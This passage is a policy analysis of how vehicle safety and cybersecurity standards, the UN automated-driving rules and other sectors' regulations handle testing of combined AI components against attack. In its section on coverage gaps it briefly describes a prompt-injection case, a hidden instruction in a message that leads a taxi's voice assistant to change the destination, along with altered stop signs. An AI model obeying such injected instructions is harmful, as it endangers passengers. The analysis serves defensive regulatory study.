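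For functions with a safety level, the standard requires tests at each stage of assembly. Engineers first test the software on its hardware, then the complete system, such as the camera, computer and brakes together, and finally the vehicle. Suppliers and carmakers must agree in writing who does which part of this work. A supplier may develop a detector before it knows which car will use it. In that case the supplier records its assumptions, for example about the height of the camera, and the company that installs the detector must check them. When a part changes, the company must analyse how the change affects other parts.

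This is classic staged testing. It works well for a fault like the loose wire, but less well for a detector that misses the sign without having a fault.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It applies when everything works as built but the design isn't good enough for the situation, or when drivers misuse a function in a foreseeable way. Developers check sensing, planning and actuators, and then the integrated system. They test it in known dangerous situations and look for ones they haven't thought of. The standard excludes cyberattacks.

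Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm warn that engineers often treat a QM rating under ISO 26262 as proof that a component can't cause harm. Engineers then don't analyze these components rigorously, even if they contain AI that can misjudge a situation without any fault.

Their example is a hands-off driving feature meant only for motorways. A perception module decides whether the car is on one. The car is on a similar road near a motorway, but the module places it on the motorway, so the car offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

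The analysis rates this event 2 for severity, 2 for exposure and 2 for controllability. The total is 6, so the function gets a QM rating, which requires no special safety measures. One more point on any scale would have put it at level A. ISO 21448 doesn't use exposure at this stage, so the team still has to assess the remaining risk because severity and controllability are both above zero.

The QM analysis also relies on the driver to switch the feature on only where it is safe. The UN regulation on driver assistance, published by EUR-Lex, likewise makes drivers responsible for control of the vehicle at all times. But as Abbaspour and colleagues point out, drivers may not know the conditions for safe activation, and in this case the car has just offered the feature.

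The paper's reading of the two standards is sound, but it includes no test of a car and assumes that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit. It also doesn't count how many companies skip the SOTIF analysis, so it shows how the mistake can happen but not how common it is.

The module's safety requirements show why performance figures for a component need to be checked by testing the whole system. One requires the module to be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the module makes five decisions a second, it makes 180,000 in ten hours, so the first limit allows 1,800 errors while the second allows only one, unless a long run of wrong answers counts as a single false classification.

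The paper also suggests a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, a module that makes one false classification every ten hours makes 1,000 of them in a million kilometres. The rest of the car would have to stop at least 999 of these errors from causing an undesired event, and testing the module alone can't show whether it does.

Two of the requirements also seem to conflict. If the module's confidence falls below 0.80, the system must ask the driver to take over and slow down under control. If confidence stays below 0.75 for more than a tenth of a second, the system must continue in a slower mode. If both refer to the same score, the first response will always have started before the second applies. The system could pass a separate test for each requirement without anyone noticing the conflict.

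### Requirements or guidance for AI?

ISO/PAS 8800 sets requirements, but only for companies that choose to follow it or whose customers insist on it. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which it can issue faster than a full standard. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) lists dozens of things that a company "shall" do and calls one group of them normative. In standards, "shall" marks what a company must do to claim conformity. Abbaspour and colleagues, however, describe the contents of ISO/PAS 8800 as recommended guidelines.

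Several of these requirements concern combinations of components. According to Hawkins, the company must test the integrated AI system as well as the components that can be tested alone. It must specify the steps in which it joins the components and verify the result as it goes. It must also confirm that the safety requirements still hold once the AI system is part of the wider driving system. If the AI falls short in some conditions, its developers must tell the team responsible for the wider system, which can then add a safeguard. Abbaspour and colleagues add that a modified AI system must be approved again before it returns to operation. These requirements are more explicit about integration and retesting than the general AI standards are.

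Hawkins applies the document to a detector for stop signs. The starting point is how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable for the whole car. From this the example derives three requirements for the detector:

- It must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.
- It must report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames where there is none.
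- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

It is right to derive a component's requirements from the behaviour of the car, but converting them into per-frame requirements can lose information. A detector that found the sign in every frame on 19 approaches and in none on the twentieth would meet the 95% requirement, yet the car would probably run one stop sign in 20. At 20 frames a second, the detector could also report a false sign every five seconds and still come close to the 99% limit. A tracker would discard most of these if they were scattered, but an advertising board that resembles a stop sign could cause false detections for several seconds.

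The example also lists six conditions that affect the detector, such as rain, glare and damage to the sign. Each has three or four levels, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, that makes 74,304 cases for this one component, more than the roughly 52,000 pictures in the example's dataset. Hawkins asks only for viable combinations, though, and fills some of the gaps with synthetic images.

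The selected detector keeps its required score until the artificial haze reaches a level of 0.5. The example ends with this component test and doesn't work through the integration steps or the validation in the wider system. Hawkins says that the example leaves out some requirements, so their absence isn't evidence that companies skip them. But readers who want an example to follow will find a detailed one only for the component, not for the combined system.

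### Attacks

ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity from a vehicle's design to the end of its support. Companies list what an attacker might do and rate the risks. They verify the security of components during integration, then validate the result at vehicle level. The standard recommends methods such as penetration testing and fuzzing. As with ISO 26262, suppliers and their customers have to agree on who does what.

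UN Regulation 155 turns much of this into law in the countries that apply it. In the EU, all new cars have had to comply since July 2024. A carmaker needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity, including risks from suppliers. For each type of vehicle, it must carry out a risk assessment that considers the vehicle's individual elements and their interactions with each other and with outside systems. Before approval, it must test whether its security measures work. The approval authority also tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks.

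Regulation 155 is closer to composition-level testing than any of the general AI rules, because it is binding, explicitly mentions interactions, and requires security tests before sale. However, the carmaker has to consider interactions in its risk assessment, while the required tests cover the measures it has put in place. If the assessment overlooks an interaction, the carmaker will have no measure against it to test.

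Such oversights are more likely with AI. The regulation's annex of example threats has headings for topics such as servers, communication channels, software updates and outside connections, but none for AI. Carmakers must also consider relevant risks that the annex doesn't list, including those from AI, but the annex is little help with these.

A printed pattern on a stop sign is especially easy to overlook. A safety team working to ISO 21448 can argue that the pattern is an attack and belongs to the security team, while the security team can argue that nobody has touched the car's electronics. A well-run company will settle who does the work, but neither team's standard clearly assigns it.

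A companion rule, UN Regulation 156, covers software updates. Before an update, the carmaker must be able to identify which other systems depend on the one it is changing. This would give a team a list of connections to retest. The rule does not specify whether the retest should include an attack.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems, as Gardner (2026) of the law firm Shoosmiths reports. There are two versions because not all countries belong to the same agreement. UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of a 1958 agreement, who recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States.

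Regulation 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of members object. The official notice (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July and gives them six months to do so. The regulation will not bind members that object or give notice that they won't apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

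The 1998 version is less binding on countries. Each member is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the text, but can decline if it explains why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that summarises documents on UN vehicle rules, reports that NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. It also reports that China has written its own mandatory standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

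Under the UN rules, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and a safety case for its driving system. It must support the safety case with simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that its test environments are credible. After sale, it must monitor the vehicles and report on how they perform. The rules set few fixed pass marks. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

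The main benchmark is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose how to show this, without favouring any approach. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, objects that the comparison is not enough without objective criteria. It also wants independent experts to check safety cases in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so that the cases don't become "unreviewed self-attestations". Both criticisms are fair. Two manufacturers could reach the same conclusion using methods so different that nobody can compare their evidence.

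### Interactions, suppliers and updates

The driving rules cover the complete system, which is a good start for finding failures that component tests miss. It is less clear how much testing assessors will consider enough. A proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would base coverage on the operating environment, the driving skills involved, the type of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, as well as how these depend on each other. All four describe the car's behaviour on the road. A test programme could cover them thoroughly with one version of the software without ever testing a slow tracker or a failed map service.

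Assessors can make up for some of this. Under another proposal, they may choose their own confirmatory tests after reading the system's description and the claims in the safety case. An assessor who sees that the car depends heavily on one connection could pick a scenario that strains that connection. The guidance may be approved in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), but it will not create new obligations.

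A British working paper in GlobalAutoRegs' October summaries considers letting authorities approve a driving system as a separate unit, much as they already approve tyres and lights. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several carmakers without repeating the whole assessment each time. The paper warns that the requirements may be hard to divide, that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. It proposes that validation still take place in vehicles. Validation in vehicles is essential because, in the stop-sign simulations, the same attack succeeded or failed depending on how hard the car braked.

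The rules on updates are also unfinished. The UN working group lists "system updates and thresholds" among its later topics. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed that findings from vehicles in service lead to corrective action and a review of the approval, and the working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. Another British paper found requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment, as well as assessments that have no matching requirement.

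Two proposals from October 2026 deal with AI directly. Japan wants the working group to examine end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. The Netherlands proposes an AI management system, under which companies would have to show that they have sound processes for data, model development, verification and changes. The Netherlands sees it as an advantage that authorities would need neither AI-specific product tests nor a new approval for each model update. This would spare companies a lot of paperwork, but it would also leave each company to decide which connections to retest after an update, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

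### How the EU AI Act applies to vehicles

The AI Act classes AI used as a vehicle safety component as high-risk but exempts it from almost all its duties for high-risk systems, including the testing duties in Articles 9 and 15. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under vehicle law. The duty to test a driving system for resistance to attack will therefore apply to carmakers only if the type-approval rules include it.

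The EU has had an approval rule for fully automated vehicles since 2022. It covers the manufacturer's safety management, traffic scenarios, the evaluation of virtual tests and data from vehicles in use (EUR-Lex). UN regulations can also become part of EU law through the type-approval system, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025). The wording of Regulations 155 and 185 is therefore likely to matter more to carmakers in Europe than the wording of the AI Act.

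### Where the gap lies

Cars already have rules for testing joined parts and rules for testing against attacks. They differ in how far they bring the two together:

| Rule | What companies test together | Who does it | Attack tests? | Does it cover a cabin assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Software and hardware, then the system, then the vehicle | Suppliers and carmaker, by agreement | No | If a fault could cause harm |
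| ISO 21448 | Sensing, planning and actuators, then the integrated system | System developer and carmaker | No, it excludes cyberattacks | If its normal behaviour could cause harm |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components, then the AI within the wider system | AI developer and the wider system's team | Not a named test | Only if it is safety-related |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Components as they are joined, then the vehicle | Suppliers and carmaker, by agreement | Recommended | Yes |
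| UN Regulation 155 | Security measures in the vehicle | Carmaker, then the authority on a sample | Security tests required, method open | Yes |
| UN Regulation 185 | The complete driving system | Manufacturer, with possible checks by the authority | Not one of the main elements | No, only driving |

Dangers created by cabin assistants can be missed. For example, a driverless taxi might have a voice assistant that can read a passenger's messages aloud and change the destination. If a stranger sends a message containing a hidden instruction, the assistant could follow it and change the destination, and the taxi would drive there while obeying every traffic rule.

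Nothing in the taxi is faulty, so ISO 26262 doesn't cover this case, and ISO 21448 leaves attacks to other standards. The driving system has met its benchmark of a competent and careful driver, who would also have gone where the passenger seemed to want to go. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers only safety-related systems, and the company may have classed the assistant as entertainment. The AI Act mainly requires an ordinary assistant of this kind to make clear to passengers that they are dealing with an AI.

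The remaining rule, Regulation 155, requires the carmaker to consider how the assistant and the driving system interact, because both are elements of the vehicle. But testers will try the hostile message only if someone thought of it during the risk assessment.

The rules provide weaker coverage if the assistant's model runs on an outside company's servers. ISO/PAS 8800 covers interactions with outside AI that can affect the vehicle's safety, but not how that AI is developed. Regulation 155 also includes outside systems in the risk assessment. But when the provider replaces the model, nothing in the car changes, so the replacement may not count as a software update under Regulation 156. The carmaker would then have no clear signal to repeat its tests.

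The car industry therefore already tests more than individual components, and supporters of a separate duty would be wrong to claim otherwise. But none of these rules explicitly requires carmakers to attack the connections between their AI components, to include attacks on sensor inputs, and to repeat those tests when a component changes. Regulation 155 would be the natural place for such a rule, because it already requires carmakers to consider interactions and to test their defences. A short amendment would be enough to extend its testing duty to the interactions named in the risk assessment.

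## Prospects for adoption in cars and other high-risk sectors

Even a short amendment to Regulation 155 would need a backer who wants composition-level testing and will pay for it. Carmakers have better reasons than most companies to do this testing, and they already own much of the equipment. Their main difficulties are that they sell many versions of their cars and the software changes often.

### What favours testing in the car industry

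One company is responsible for the whole car. Under type approval, an authority can demand evidence about how the car's AI components interact and withhold approval until the company provides it. No authority has that power over the office assistant, whose parts belong to several departments and suppliers.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and US law makes a testing duty harder to write. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective. Unlike a maximum braking distance, a requirement to look for dangerous interactions probably wouldn't qualify, because two competent teams could search in different places and reach different results. Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN rules on automated driving into its own regulations, but manufacturers may follow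 them anyway for consistency across markets.

In the United States, the pressure is more likely to come after sale, through recalls and lawsuits. The EU is strengthening the pressure from lawsuits with its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with it, including connected ones. A carmaker could therefore hardly defend itself by showing that each component met its own specification.

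Liability can also discourage testing. If a company finds a dangerous interaction between components and does not fix it, a court can order the company to disclose the test report, which would help an injured person's case. Some legal departments may therefore prefer not to test, and a rule requiring the tests would remove that option.

Carmakers already have most of the equipment for these tests, because they simulate traffic to develop and approve their driving systems. Suppose a company lists 40 connections between AI components and makes 300 simulated attempts to cause a failure at each. If none succeeds, the company can be 95% confident that each connection's failure rate is below 1% under the simulated conditions. At five minutes a run, the 12,000 runs take 1,000 hours on one computer, or 20 hours on 50 computers. Ten attempts per connection on a real car, at ten minutes each, add about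 67 hours.

A company that spends years developing a car can afford these costs. The larger expense is the skilled staff who have to choose the 40 connections, build realistic scenarios and investigate every failure. The calculation also covers only one version of one car.

### What engineers say about the obstacles

Good evidence on how carmakers and their suppliers apply the new AI rules is scarce. The most direct account is *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology done in partnership with IBM. It is based on interviews with 18 specialists, 11 of whom worked in Sweden. Twelve interviews covered how companies apply ISO/PAS 8800 and what hinders them, and six covered the students' proposals for making it easier to apply.

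Some of the specialists knew ISO/PAS 8800, but the students found no formal use of it in practice. They suggest one reason is that the document is new and its requirements will change, so a company that conforms now may have to redo the work. An interviewee called this "a chicken and egg thing" because the industry is waiting for a settled standard, which isn't possible until the industry has more experience.

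The finding is plausible, but it can't show how many carmakers apply ISO/PAS 8800. Most interviewees knew the concepts only in general terms and had no particular practical experience, and the students gave them a short introduction to the subject.

Carmakers evidently had problems combining software components before they added much AI. One interviewee said of the number of versions, "you cannot test that many variants. You have to take risks." The same person explained that when a part fails after five years, the replacement's software has to work with the software in all the vehicle's other control units, so the manufacturer needs a set of versions that are compatible across the whole vehicle.

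This interviewee also said that writing a safety case for each of thousands of updates makes no sense, that auditors are usually reasonable about this, and that companies claim to comply with ISO 26262 without doing everything in it. These are serious claims from a single industry researcher. Two functional safety specialists supported a milder version, describing teams that write the software first and leave the requirements or the hazard analysis until the end. If composition-level testing became one more document to write after the software is finished, it would probably be treated the same way.

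Company structure adds to the problem. The thesis cites a 2024 study by Resing, which found that carmakers traditionally divide their engineers into teams by control unit or area of the vehicle, and that these teams work largely alone. Resing also found that tests with real hardware need manual steps, which slow an otherwise automatic update process. A company that wants to release software every week has a reason to skip those steps, even though they are the most likely to reveal a delay or mismatch that the simulator leaves out.

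A supplier that sells a detector to five carmakers may resist revealing its training data or known weaknesses to any of them. Without this information, a carmaker can still attack the finished car, but it will find failures harder to trace. National differences also add paperwork, because the same test result might support an approval in Europe, a manufacturer's own certification in the United States and compliance with China's separate standard.

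Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld recommend that carmakers sell fewer and better-defined variants, a decision for senior managers rather than testers. This is also the cheapest way to make composition-level testing feasible. Their interviewees also saw some promise in AI tools. One said that engineers now collect the evidence for a safety case by hand from many places, and that it would help greatly if AI could do this. None of the six who discussed such tools would accept development without any human involvement.

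### What Waymo's record adds

Tests before release can only estimate how a car will behave on the road. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has driven far enough for its crash record to count as evidence. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026 and had about 183 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,024 expected for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

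An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. But the institute's results differ from Waymo's on which city has the largest reduction. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, at 90%. The analyses count different crashes over different distances, so both may be right, but a single percentage is a poor summary of how safe the cars are.

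On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo said the recent construction-zone encounters involved no collisions or injuries.

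The ban is consistent with the crash figures, because a car that drives among construction workers without hitting anyone isn't counted as a crash. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways. So while the record is strong evidence about crashes on city streets, it provides almost no evidence about driving in closed freeway lanes.

Earlier repairs had not ended the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) describes more than a dozen incidents from April onward in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted its freeway driving and updated the software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

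*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the recall notice lists at least eight lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, a software update on 6 November, and three more cars in coned-off lanes a few days later. The Associated Press dates a three-car incident to the day before that update. If these are the same cars, the incident does not show that the November update failed. The June update is harder to defend because cars were entering closed lanes again within four months, although ramp signs and rows of cones may have been separate problems.

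None of these accounts establishes that a faulty interaction between components was responsible. The cars may have failed to recognise the cones, relied on an outdated map, or recognised the closure and planned the wrong path. The case is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that component tests miss failures caused by interactions between components. Whatever the cause, it would have been useful to test the whole system with many kinds of closure and to repeat the test after every update.

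Road driving is most useful for revealing rare situations that nobody thought to test. If a hazard arises once in 10 million miles, a car driven for a million miles has about a 10% chance of encountering it, while Waymo's 271 million miles would include about 27 encounters. But Waymo changed its software many times over that distance, so the total is better evidence for its working methods than for the combination of components it runs today.

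The suspension also shows how strong the commercial incentive can be. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in every market that had them, although the order covered only California. The state will lift its ban when Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. This gives the company a very strong reason to test how its cars handle closures, but less reason to test interactions that have not yet caused public incidents.

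### Medicine, aviation and finance

Other regulated sectors already attack whole systems to some degree, and finance goes furthest:

| Sector | Must companies attack the whole system? | Do the tests reach AI parts? | What happens after a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (US) | Expected for connected devices, through FDA guidance | Yes, as software, but attacks specific to AI appear mainly in a draft | The maker may need a new review, unless the change follows a plan the FDA has authorised |
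| Aviation (EU) | Protection is binding, and attack tests are one accepted way to show it | In principle, but the detailed rules for AI are new or still proposals | The maker needs approval for the change |
| Finance (EU) | Yes, for institutions that the authorities select | Yes, if the AI supports a critical function, though the law doesn't single it out | No automatic attack test, but one at least every three years |

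US law requires makers of connected medical devices to give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends penetration tests, fuzzing and a check for "vulnerability chaining", in which several small weaknesses combine into a serious one. That check is very close to composition-level testing. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that ignores it has to convince the FDA in some other way that its device is secure.

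The FDA also lets the maker of an AI device get planned changes authorised in advance, and Mirto and colleagues note that its guidance on these plans is final. The maker must describe the effect of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. A company that plans to update both an image reader and the program that ranks urgent cases would have to consider the two updates together. The plan covers only the maker's own changes, so a hospital that connects the device to a new records system may create a combination that nobody has assessed.

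Guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is less settled. The FDA's document, which discusses threats such as poisoned training data, is a non-binding draft, according to Mirto and colleagues. EU medical device law requires documentation and post-market surveillance, but the surveillance starts too late to count as proactive testing.

Aviation has the clearest legal wording on interactions between systems. EU certification rules for large aeroplanes require makers to protect systems against unauthorised electronic interference, and to consider each system separately and in relation to others. One accepted method is "refutation", in which testers try to show that the protections don't work. Because the wording concerns electronic interference, it probably wouldn't cover a misleading pattern painted beside a runway, just as an altered stop sign can be left uncovered by both of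 two vehicle standards.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began joint work in 2019 on a process for developing and approving machine learning in aircraft, concentrating first on models that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. Under its earlier concept paper, applicants would identify threats specific to machine learning and verify that their defences work. Aircraft configurations also change slowly and under tight control, so a team can test a combination before it becomes obsolete, an advantage that no standard can give carmakers.

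Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required all but the smallest financial institutions to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Institutions that the authorities select must also undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. Detailed rules require the attack phase to last at least twelve weeks.

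Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant that reads customers' letters and can change repayment schedules. If the assistant supports a critical function, it belongs within the scope of these tests. But the testers will take the easiest route to a goal such as moving money, so they may get in with a stolen password and never send the assistant a hostile letter. If the bank updates the model monthly, the model will also change about 36 times between tests. DORA is therefore a good precedent for requiring companies to test whole systems by attacking them, but it does little to ensure that anyone will test a particular connection to an AI component.

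The most useful part of DORA for carmakers is its rule that contracts for technology supporting critical functions must oblige the supplier to take part and cooperate fully in the attack test. Banks therefore don't have to negotiate this point from scratch with every large provider. Vehicle law could require the same clause without prescribing a single test method.

### Four routes and how to recognise them

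New guidance under existing rules is probably the fastest route to adoption, because it needs no new law and the UN working group is already writing guidance on its driving regulation. A sign of progress would be guidance that counts connections between AI components as part of test coverage, or an approval authority asking for a list of those connections. There is perhaps a 60% chance that at least one major vehicle authority will publish such guidance by the end of 2029, and perhaps a 25% chance that it will also require testers to attack those connections.

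A clause in a standard would take longer but could reach more companies. ISO allows a publicly available specification to stand for three years and renews it at most once. ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in December 2024, so a decision is due around the end of 2027, and the document can't stay in its present form beyond 2030. A draft successor that required attack tests where AI components meet, or made a named team responsible for altered road signs, would be clear evidence that such a clause is on the way. ISO is likely to publish a successor by 2030, but it will probably leave most attacks to the separate security standard. Companies would then have better integration tests but much the same gap in testing for attacks.

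Large buyers could act before either of these. A carmaker can require a supplier to give notice before it replaces a model, and a taxi operator or hospital group can ask for test results from the exact combination it is buying. Such requirements are easier to observe in public tenders and the standard contract terms that industry groups publish than in private contracts. They will probably spread first among large finance and vehicle companies. Small buyers have little bargaining power and may have to accept whatever evidence the supplier offers.

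Insurers are likely to follow others in requiring tests of combined components, at least for cars, because they set prices mainly from past claims. Waymo, for example, has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare its claims with those of human drivers. But claims accumulate too slowly to show whether a recent update created a dangerous combination. Insurance for office assistants and other AI agents may change sooner, because insurers can use an application form to ask thousands of companies whether anyone has run test attacks on the agent, with its real tools and permissions, since its last change. A discount for companies that answer "yes" would be an early sign of this change. Stronger evidence would be an insurer refusing a claim because the company replaced a model and did not retest the product.
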